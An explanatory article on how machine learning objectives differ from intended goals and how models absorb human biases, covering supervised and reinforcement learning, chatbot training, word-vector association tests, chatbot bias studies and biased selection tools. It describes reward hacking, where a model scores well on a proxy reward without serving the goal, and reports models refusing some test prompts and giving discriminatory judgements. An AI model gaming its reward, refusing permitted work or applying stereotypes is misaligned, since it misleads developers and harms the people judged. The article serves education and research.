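# How machine learning systems come to pursue proxies and learn human biases

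## What a model is trained to do, and how that can differ from what was wanted

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out their rules. The makers supply data and a numerical measure of success, and an algorithm adjusts the program (the model) until it does well on that measure. The measure is called the objective, and training works by increasing or decreasing it. The objective is rarely the same as the intended goal, which is what the makers or users want the system to achieve. A company that wants a helpful chatbot can't measure helpfulness directly, so it collects ratings of answers and trains on those. A bank that wants borrowers who will repay might train on its past lending decisions. Ratings and past decisions are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the goal.

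Training a model on a proxy instead of the intended goal can cause two problems. The proxy may reflect human prejudice, which the model then reproduces. Or the model may score well on the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal. Researchers call this second problem reward hacking or specification gaming. A little arithmetic shows what training does to a model, which helps explain how both problems arise.

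### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning each training example has two parts: an input, such as a pupil's essay, and a label, the recorded answer that the model should predict, such as "pass" or "fail". A loss function turns the mismatch between prediction and label into a number. Code a pass as $y = 1$ and a fail as $y = 0$, and let the model $f$ output a number between 0 and 1 for each essay $x$. A common loss is then the squared error, $(y - f(x))^2$. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, describe training as the search for the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples at hand:

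$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2$$

An algorithm does the search mechanically. It calculates which way to move each of the model's internal numbers to lower the average, moves them all a little, and repeats.

This kind of prediction doesn't require a theory of why the labels come out as they do. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau to estimate the odds that a person of a given age would die within the year. The records contained enough information to price an annuity.

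What does the lowest average loss look like? Suppose a hundred essays are identical in every feature that the model receives, and examiners passed 70 of them. The model has to give all hundred the same number $p$. At $p = 0.9$ the average squared error is $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$. At $p = 0.5$ it is 0.25 again. At $p = 0.7$ it is 0.21, and no other value does better. In general, if a share $\eta$ of such essays has the label "pass", the average loss is

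$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = \eta(1-\eta) + (p-\eta)^2.$$

The term $\eta(1-\eta)$ does not depend on the model's prediction, and the other term is zero only when $p = \eta$. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) gives this proof and extends it to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. According to *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), this property is what justifies using cross-entropy for classification at all.

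A model that minimises prediction error approaches the conditional distribution of the recorded label, which is how often each label occurs given the input. This holds whatever the label records. Suppose examiners grading equally good essays pass 80% of the tidy ones and 60% of the untidy ones. If the input includes the handwriting, the best predictions of a pass are 0.8 for tidy essays and 0.6 for untidy ones. Predicting 0.7 for both would be fairer to the writers but would increase the model's loss.

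The word "approaches" is accurate only if the model is flexible enough to represent the pattern, there are many examples, and the search succeeds. A model that fits a small sample too closely will do badly on new essays. More data reduces that error but doesn't remove the effect of the examiners' taste for neatness, since another million scripts marked by the same examiners would only give more precise estimates of the 0.8 and the 0.6.

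The decision also depends on how the predicted probability is used. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains that the best prediction depends on the loss. Under a loss that counts mistakes, the best prediction is the most likely label, so both tidy and untidy writers would be predicted to pass. If a college instead admitted only those with a probability above 0.7, the twenty-point gap between the groups would lead it to admit all the tidy writers and none of the untidy ones.

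### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning does without a recorded right answer. The system acts, receives a score and adjusts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat to show the parts. The state is the current room temperature. The actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state, perhaps "on below 70, off otherwise". Training starts from more or less random switching and shifts the policy towards whatever has earned more reward. Its objective is the expected total reward,

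$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r(s_t, a_t)$ the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ the number of steps, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The expectation is an average over the chance events in the room and in the policy. The formula has no term for wear on the boiler, so a policy that flicked the heater on and off every few seconds could score as well as a gentle one.

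Supervised learning uses examples that are fixed before training begins, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from experience that its own actions produce, so training can lead to behaviour that nobody demonstrated. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, stresses that the method cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. In one case it describes, a model's search queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed the same format check and the reward stayed flat. Learning began once the attempts differed from each other, with no change to the reward. The same limit should apply to loopholes, so a system would have to stumble on one before training could reinforce it.

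### How companies train a chatbot

A chatbot goes through several rounds of training, and the objective changes along the way. In the first round, pretraining, engineers take a very large body of text, mostly from the web, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and train a model to predict each token from the ones before it. This is supervised learning in which the label is whatever the writer put next. As with the essays, the model approaches the distribution of continuations in its text, including the foolish ones. Lambert compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some facts about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later rounds, gave the name and his dates in office and stopped.

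Fine-tuning on example answers, or instruction tuning, keeps the next-token loss but changes the training text to questions paired with good replies. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million for Tülu 3, most of them generated by other models.

An example answer shows one acceptable reply and leaves open which of two replies is better. Preference training supplies that comparison. People, or another model in their place, choose between pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict the choices. It gives every answer a score, and the usual formula makes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depend on the difference between the scores:

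$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, with the chatbot as the policy and a whole answer as the action. Engineers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point. Lambert says they need it because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective". Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

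The most recent addition is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives as an advantage that every prompt in the model's training set could be checked automatically, which avoided the need to train a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal. This stage was small at first. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on it for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining, and the share has risen since. Not all developers follow the full sequence. The makers of reasoning models and of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, often leave out preference training, according to *What Broke & Why*, while the leading chatbots go through many rounds of several kinds.

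*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*$ for what the developers want from an answer and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward used in training. It calls $\tilde{r}$ misspecified when it doesn't rank answers in the same order as $r^*$. A reward that was five points too high for every answer would therefore do no harm, but one that was too high only for long answers would teach a chatbot to be long-winded. According to the paper, every source of reward can introduce such errors. Human comparisons reduce many considerations to a single number, and an AI judge passes on its own blind spots. An automatic checker usually tests only the result, so a lucky guess can earn as much reward as a proof.

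### From the goal to the behaviour

People start with a goal, choose a proxy for it, and collect training data that record the proxy. The model learns a behaviour from the data, and people then use the model in conditions that the data may not have covered. An error can enter at each of these steps. An example from a school with no computers can illustrate this. Suppose a ministry wants pupils who can handle numbers in daily life, and it judges schools by their pupils' marks in a written arithmetic exam.

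The exam leaves out estimating and mental arithmetic. A school that drops both to drill old papers will rise in the rankings while its pupils get worse at what the ministry wanted. Perfect marking would not help, because the problem is the choice of proxy. The marks may well have been a fair guide before the ministry began to rank schools by them, when no school had a reason to teach to the exam. This is Goodhart's law. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* credits its best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about examinations. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, about measures of the money supply that stopped tracking inflation once central banks used them to guide policy. A first-person account that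 a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line.

Even if the exam is a good one, people still mark it, and if they take off points for untidy figures, the records measure penmanship as well as arithmetic. Pupils who were ill on the day are missing from the records altogether. These errors are in the data, so rewriting the questions would not remove them.

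Even careful marking can fail to show what a pupil has learned. Suppose that in every past paper, the problems containing the word "altogether" called for addition. A pupil who adds whenever the word appears will get the same marks on those problems as one who understands them, and more practice on the same papers won't reveal the difference. Researchers call a feature like this word a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but isn't the feature the makers meant the model to use.

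The difference shows when the second pupil takes a job in a shop, where a customer has paid a deposit and asks how much is left to pay altogether. Goal misgeneralisation is when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that had only coincided with the intended one during training. New conditions can also cause errors when the learning was sound, just as pupils who correctly learned the rate of sales tax will get their sums wrong when the government changes it. A mismatch between the training data and the data a model meets in use is called distribution shift, and Duarte and colleagues draw attention to a form of it that is easy to miss, in which only the frequency of the labels changes. Suppose a program for spotting copied essays is trained on data in which half the essays were copied. For an essay with features nine times as common in copied work as in honest work,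 the program should give a 0.9 probability of copying. In a school where one essay in a hundred is copied, the chance that this same essay is copied is about 8%. A teacher who knows the true frequency can correct the figure with Bayes' theorem, but one who doesn't will accuse many honest pupils.

### Two senses of bias

"Bias" can refer to two things, and a model can have either without the other. In statistics, bias is the average amount by which an estimate is above or below the true value. Social bias is a systematic difference, which a system's users would not endorse, in how the system treats or describes groups of people.

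Suppose two groups of pupils do equally good work that deserves 60 marks, but examiners give one group 60 and the other 55. A model that predicts 60 and 55 has no statistical bias as a predictor of marks, but it has a social bias learned from its labels. A model that predicts 65 for everybody treats the groups alike, but has a statistical bias of five marks as an estimate of the work's quality. By that standard, the first model is also statistically biased, by minus five marks for one group. Whether a model is statistically biased depends on which quantity it is supposed to estimate, so a developer's report that a model is unbiased means little unless it names that quantity. In practice, the recorded mark is often the only quantity on file, so the easiest test is to compare predictions with recorded marks, which the first model passes.

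## Stereotypes learned from text, from word vectors to chatbots

A language model's labels are the words that people wrote next. A large collection of ordinary texts, such as film reviews, records what people think of women or of Black Americans, even though the writers weren't trying to record it. A model that learns to predict these texts learns those patterns along with the grammar. Psychologists already had a test for such patterns in people, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Since 2016 researchers have adapted it to word vectors, then to chatbots, and most recently to chatbots that write out their reasoning before they answer.

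The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, measures how fast participants can sort words using two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In a later round, the experimenter swaps the pairings. People are usually quicker in the first round, and psychologists take the gap as a sign of how closely the ideas that share a key are linked in memory. When the experimenters used first names instead of flowers and insects, participants were quicker when names common among white Americans shared a key with pleasant words.

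### How word vectors pick up associations

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and an algorithm computes it from the words that occur nearby. Suppose someone counts how often six words turn up near "salary" and near "dinner" in a small collection of text. The two counts for each word make a crude vector. Words with similar neighbours have vectors that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

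$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For "engineer" and "he" in the invented counts below, it is (10 × 40 + 0 × 30) / (10 × 50) = 0.8.

| Word | Near "salary" | Near "dinner" | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 40 | 30 | | | |
| she | 30 | 40 | | | |
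| engineer | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| mechanic | 12 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| nurse | 0 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| hairdresser | 5 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.97 | −0.11 |

The text need never put "engineer" in the same sentence as "he". The two words come out close because both turn up near "salary".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, built a version of the IAT on this measure. They described the method and results at length in a draft the year before, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). The test takes two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two lists of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. Each target word $w$ gets a score for how much closer it is to one attribute list than to the other:

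$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the average scores of the two target lists and divides by the spread of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w,A,B)}$$

In the table, let $X$ be "engineer" and "mechanic", $Y$ be "nurse" and "hairdresser", and the attributes be "he" and "she". The averages are 0.154 and −0.154, the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.161, and $d$ is about 1.9, out of a maximum of 2. Because the formula divides by the spread, $d$ measures how cleanly the two lists separate. If every difference in the last column were a hundredth as large, $d$ would still be 1.9, so a large effect size doesn't show whether the gap is big enough to matter in a program that uses the vectors.

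Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a ready-made set of vectors with 300 numbers per word, computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies but dropped some names that were too rare in the text.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
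| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male terms with mathematics, female terms with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male terms with science, female terms with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The effects in the two columns point in the same direction, but their sizes can't be compared. The experiments on people measured the responses of individual participants, while the word vectors are an average over everyone whose writing went into the corpus. The 1.81 for careers is therefore not evidence that the web is more sexist than the volunteers who took the test.

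The researchers also scored 50 occupations for closeness to female words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in American labour statistics for 2015. For 50 first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census records was 0.84. The vectors therefore reflected some facts about the labour market, learned in the same way as the preference for certain names.

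*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) argues that studies of this kind usually rely on small word lists, and that many lack neutral control words to show what score to expect without bias. The choice of lists also limits which biases a study can find. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) avoided this limit with an algorithm that searched the vectors without a list of biases to look for. In a test with crowdworkers, the biases it found largely agreed with human stereotypes.

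### Taking the gender out of a vector

Vectors allow a kind of arithmetic with meanings. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". The same arithmetic turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker", which gave Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) their title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* Because the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" all point in roughly one direction, they proposed finding that direction and subtracting it from every word that ought to be neutral.

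In the invented table, "he" has a higher count for "salary" and a lower count for "dinner" than "she" does. Removing the direction of that difference changes the engineer's counts from (10, 0) to (5, 5) and the nurse's from (0, 10) to (5, 5). Both words are then equally close to "he" and "she", so the association test would detect no gender association.

Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, though. "Nurse" and "hairdresser" share other neighbours, perhaps words about appointments or looking after people, and "engineer" and "mechanic" share a different set. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that, because of these remaining similarities, words that had leaned female still clustered together after the repair, as did words that had leaned male. A simple classifier could tell from the "debiased" vectors which group a word had come from. The repair had removed what the test measured, but a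 program that learned from the repaired vectors could still treat nurses and hairdressers as one kind of person and engineers and mechanics as another.

Engineers have largely replaced fixed word vectors with language models, which compute a new vector for a word in every sentence. But the effort to remove bias from word vectors is still an early example of a measure of bias improving while much of the bias remained.

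### Why a model's output can exaggerate its data

The models described so far only reproduced the biases in their data, but Zhao and colleagues (2017) found one that amplified them. It was trained to label what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. The cook was a woman in 67% of the training images of cooking, but the model labeled the cook as a woman in 84% of new ones. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites this result as evidence that models can be more biased than the datasets that trained them.

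This can happen when a program turns accurate probabilities into single labels. Suppose that steam hides the cook's face in half the new photographs and that the other half show the cook clearly. The model is always right on the clear photographs, so it labels 67% of them "woman". For the steamy ones it can use only the base rate, so its best estimate is a 0.67 probability of a woman. If the program has to output a single label, it outputs the more likely one, "woman", every time. The overall rate is halfway between 67% and 100%, or 83.5%.

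The same example shows why changing the training data may not produce the output rate the developer wants. If the share of women in the training images falls from 67% to 51%, the model still answers "woman" for every steamy picture, and the output stays at 83.5%. If the share falls to 49%, the model answers "man" for all of them, and the output drops to 33.5%. No mixture of training images produces a rate of 67%. A program that drew its answers at random in proportion to its probabilities would reach 67%, but it would make more mistakes about individual cooks.

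Balancing the data can also fail because photographs contain much that nobody labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Wang and colleagues balanced a training set so that each label occurred equally often with men and with women, but the models still amplified the link between labels and gender. If the pictures of women more often have children in the background, for example, the model can use the children as a cue to gender. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues left the data alone and instead constrained the predictions to keep the ratio of women to men near the one in the training set.

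### Chatbots that pass the direct questions

After preference training, most chatbots no longer endorse a stereotype when asked about it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024, *Nature*) tested for stereotypes indirectly. They gave models the same content in Standard American English and in African American English and asked for judgements about the speaker, without mentioning race. Such a pair might be "He is always doing too much" and "He be doing too much", which Dunlap and McCoy (2026) use in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* to illustrate a verb form that marks habitual action.

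*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reports that several widely used models in Hofmann's study gave speakers of African American English lower-status jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. The same models described African Americans positively when the researchers asked about them directly.

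Dunlap and McCoy studied the opposite task, in which a model writes the dialect itself. They had three models produce interviews in the voice of African American speakers and compared these with 272 real ones. Llama 3 used the habitual "be" only 14% as often as the real speakers did. The models' sentences were on average slightly more positive in tone than the real ones, and GPT-4o-mini's were clearly more so. Yet in the sample the researchers read by hand, the life stories repeatedly featured absent fathers, gangs and basketball as a way out, a pattern that measuring tone alone would have missed.

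Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the IAT for chatbots. They first gave GPT-4 the standard direct tests, with questions such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough. When the text gave no grounds for an answer, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information 98% of the time. Then, in an indirect test, they gave the model a list of words and two names, say Julia and Ben, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for Ben, minus 1. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word was paired with the stereotypical name.

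In one run, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five arts or humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" two arts or humanities subjects and five sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In a run on race, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

The researchers ran more than 33,000 prompts of this kind on eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models from 2023 and 2024. On average, they found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, with Asian and Hispanic names the exceptions. Not every association was hostile, since the models linked gay people with positive words. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores than small ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

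These associations may not be "implicit" in the psychologist's sense. The human test relies on speed, which leaves people little time to correct themselves, whereas a chatbot writes its associations out in full. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which used a similar test, says its scores should be read as explicit associations between meanings, not as unconscious attitudes. Bai and colleagues also caution against comparing their scores with human ones. They measured the gap between a model's answers to direct questions and its behaviour on a task that doesn't look like a question about prejudice.

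### Counting the steps of reasoning

When models reason before they answer, the length of their reasoning is something closer to a reaction time. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) counted the reasoning tokens that five models used. Each prompt listed the words for two groups and two categories, gave a sorting rule, and asked the model to sort one name. In one condition the rule might be always to sort men under "career" and women under "family", and in the other it was reversed. In the paper's illustration, sorting "Steve" under "career" takes 64 reasoning tokens, and sorting him under "family" takes 192.

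Four of the models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B, spent more tokens on the counter-stereotypical rule in most of the ten tests. For o3-mini the average increase was 53%. The effect also appeared for flowers and insects, so the test partly measures the extra processing needed to follow a rule that runs against the usual pattern of language. The extra tokens alone don't show that the answer would be different.

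Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception. It spent more tokens on the stereotypical rule in the tests of race and gender, and fewer in those of flowers, musical instruments and age. It refused 21% of all prompts, nearly always in the tests of race, and named the IAT in about one in six of the answers it completed. Lee and Lai don't settle on a cause. Claude may have learned from its safety training to handle such material with care. Recognising the test doesn't easily explain the result, because Claude mentioned the IAT mostly under the counter-stereotypical rule, where it used fewer tokens.

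The models also differed in when they refused: 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when the rule agreed with it. Both companies had presumably trained their models to avoid offensive content, but with opposite effects on which sentences the models would complete. All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released successors, so the numbers apply only to that generation.

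Researchers have not settled whether reasoning reduces the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran Bai and colleagues' tests with and without reasoning and found that reasoning reduced the bias only in some cases. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found no significant reduction across ten models.

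### Faces and moral dilemmas

Image models can also refuse to apply a stereotype when answering a question, then apply it when editing a picture. KhudaBukhsh's *AI models alter faces to give people stereotypical 'gay,' 'straight' or 'criminal' features* describes a study accepted for the 2026 EMNLP conference on language processing. He and his students gave 1,002 computer-generated faces to OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and asked whether each person was gay or straight. The models refused, responding that nobody can tell this from a face. When the researchers asked them to make the person "look gay" or "look straight", GPT complied more than 70% of the time and Gemini more than 99%.

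A separate image classifier could then tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones in 83% to 88% of cases, so the changes to hair, features and expression were systematic. To follow such an instruction, a model has to treat orientation as having a look and change something in the picture. The experiment therefore shows that the models can draw on visual stereotypes, but not how often they would do so unasked. The researchers also asked the models to describe the people in the altered pictures, this time without mentioning orientation. Jobs in fashion and theatre came up more often for the "gay" versions, and sport more often for the "straight" ones.

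In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten models released by nine companies between April 2025 and June 2026. Their findings complicate the earlier results, which might suggest that chatbots simply carry the old stereotypes in a subtler form. In the first task, the models read short phrases in the style of a young child, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and had to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. The score runs from 0, if the answer always fits the stereotype, to 1, if it never does.

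Mistral Small 4 scored 0.39 on boyish phrases and 0.16 on girlish ones, so it was more likely to pair a girl with a Superman figure than a boy with a doll. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.01 and 0.31. Qwen3.6 never gave a boyish phrase to a girl. Five models showed no significant difference between the two scores. But every score was below 0.4, so all ten models mostly gave the stereotyped answer.

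In the second task, Bolzoni and Capraro asked models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman and 7.00 for abusing a man, but 7.00 for torturing either. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 to everything, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7. All seven models that had a gap rated harming the man as more acceptable. Bolzoni and Capraro note that people in experiments also tend to protect women from harm, so the direction of the gap could come from the training text. They used one wording in one language, and answers to such a strange question may reveal little about ordinary use. Still, companies train their models on much the same web, so differences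 this large suggest that a good deal depends on what each company does afterwards.

### Why preference training can leave associations in place

Suppose a user asks during preference training whether women make bad managers. A rater who sees one answer that agrees and another that rejects the idea will choose the second, and the chatbot learns to give answers like it. Now suppose the user asks which of two people, Julia or Ben, should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. An answer that gives Julia the weddings workshop is polite and reasonable on its own. The bias is a pattern across hundreds of such answers, so a rater who judges one pair at a time cannot see it.

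So the comparisons do little to weaken the association. The penalty for drifting from the starting point also tends to preserve what the model learned from text wherever the comparisons don't address it. This would produce a chatbot that has new opinions but keeps its old associations, which is what Bai and colleagues found.

This explanation is plausible but has had few direct tests. Marin-Llobet and colleagues, citing Hofmann and others, report that alignment training reduced overt bias but had no apparent effect on covert bias, which grew with model size. Their paper is a commentary arguing for regulation, and its claim that bias intensifies with each generation is hard to reconcile with Bolzoni and Capraro's mixed results across ten models. They also note that better tests are difficult because copies of a model from successive stages of training are rarely available to outside researchers,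 who therefore can't see when an association appears or whether it survives.

Open models allow a partial comparison before and after the later training, which sometimes makes bias worse. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on conflict stories that differed only in the offender's sex. The tuned models gave more structured advice, and they often became more punitive towards men while keeping a therapeutic tone towards women. Bai and colleagues hypothesise that, because raters judge answers relative to each other, training on their judgements might also strengthen relative biases already in the text.

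Some repairs leave the model itself unchanged. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company quietly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' requests. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, give this as an example of output that looks diverse while the underlying bias remains. That might be enough for a user who only wants varied pictures, but it doesn't help with requests that the added words don't cover.

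### Are some of the associations simply true?

If most engineers are men, a model that links engineers with men has learned a fact, and the correlation of 0.90 with labour statistics looks like a success. Caliskan and colleagues accept much of this. They call any regularity that a system has learned a "bias" and only the harmful ones "prejudice". They argue that an algorithm can't tell from the data which regularities are harmful, because the harm depends on how people use the result.

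The objection doesn't cover all the results, because there is no fact about how pleasant a first name is. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with identical résumés under different names, and applicants with European American names got 50% more invitations to interview than those with African American names. The European American names also score as more pleasant in the word vectors. The vectors may accurately record how Americans wrote about people with those names, but that doesn't make them accurate about the people themselves.

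Even a true average can mislead when a model applies it to one person. Suppose 80% of engineers in a country are men, and a manager asks a chatbot which of two colleagues, a man or a woman, should inspect a bridge. If their files show that both are qualified engineers with ten years' experience, the 80% figure is irrelevant to the choice. A chatbot that still picks the man more often has used the average where better information was available. If it picks the man every time, it has also treated a majority as a rule, as the photograph labeller did.

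Removing the knowledge altogether would also have drawbacks. A historian may want to know how many engineers were women in 1950. Bai and colleagues add that a model with no associations couldn't recognise a stereotype in someone else's text. So the aim has to depend on how a system will be used, and can't be a score of zero on every test. This is why the definition of social bias refers to what a system's users would endorse.

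### Do the tests predict harmful decisions?

Psychologists disagree about how well the IAT predicts what people do. Caliskan and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants' scores did not predict how well they cooperated with others. Bias in a model's word vectors may also be a poor predictor of how systems built on them behave, since earlier studies found little correlation between the two.

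Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions by having it do the word task and then make a related choice, such as who leads which workshop. A one-point rise in the association score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory choice. For a choice that would otherwise be even, that raises the probability from 50% to about 73%. Scores from word vectors predicted the choices less well.

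However, the experiment's design favours finding a link between the word lists and the decisions. The researchers wrote the decisions to match the lists, which they acknowledge makes the test less like real life. GPT-4 also did both tasks in the same prompt, so writing "Julia" next to "wedding" could itself have influenced the later choice. Much of the bias disappeared when the researchers asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 then agreed in 91% of cases that a female student should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities.

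Jia and colleagues provide some support from medicine. In their ten models, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks, and the association scores were highest for race and social class. The tasks used test cases, not real patients. No study described here checked whether a deployed chatbot's score predicted its decisions. Bai and colleagues recommend the word test as a first indicator of where to look, and the evidence supports about that much. A hospital or employer that wants to know whether a model discriminates would learn more by giving it realistic files that differ only in the person's name.

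## Selection tools trained on past human decisions

An employer's old application files are a set of labelled examples, with the CV as the input and acceptance or rejection as the label. A model trained on these files can score new applicants in seconds, but it predicts the selectors' decisions. If the selectors preferred men to equally good women, the model that predicts their decisions most accurately will prefer men too.

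### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known example is a tool that Amazon built and then dropped. Most accounts of it are based on one Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which cites five anonymous people familiar with the project. They said that a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, began building programs in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms.

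By 2015 Amazon had realised that its scores for applicants to software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to be neutral to the terms it had found, but other terms could still have the same effect. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

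Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. The story doesn't give the size of the penalty for the word "women's", the number of applicants it affected, or a clear account of what the models predicted.

That last gap matters because the number of men among the CVs doesn't fully explain why the tool preferred men, though that is the usual explanation. Imagine that 800 men and 200 women apply to a company and it hires a quarter of each. A model that predicts who gets hired will give both sexes 0.25, however few the women are. Something else has to lower the women's scores. Perhaps the selectors had rejected women at a higher rate, or perhaps the tool scored new CVs by their resemblance to those of earlier recruits, four-fifths of whom in this example are men. What Dastin's sources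 said fits either explanation.

### The admissions program at St George's

Much more is documented about a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1980s. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wrote it to save time on the first sift of applications and, he hoped, to make selection more consistent. According to *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), he analysed how staff chose candidates and modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. From 1982 it did all the initial selection. Franglen made the adjustments himself, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense, but he had the same objective as someone training a model on past decisions.

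The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the Commission for Racial Equality found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three points on average.

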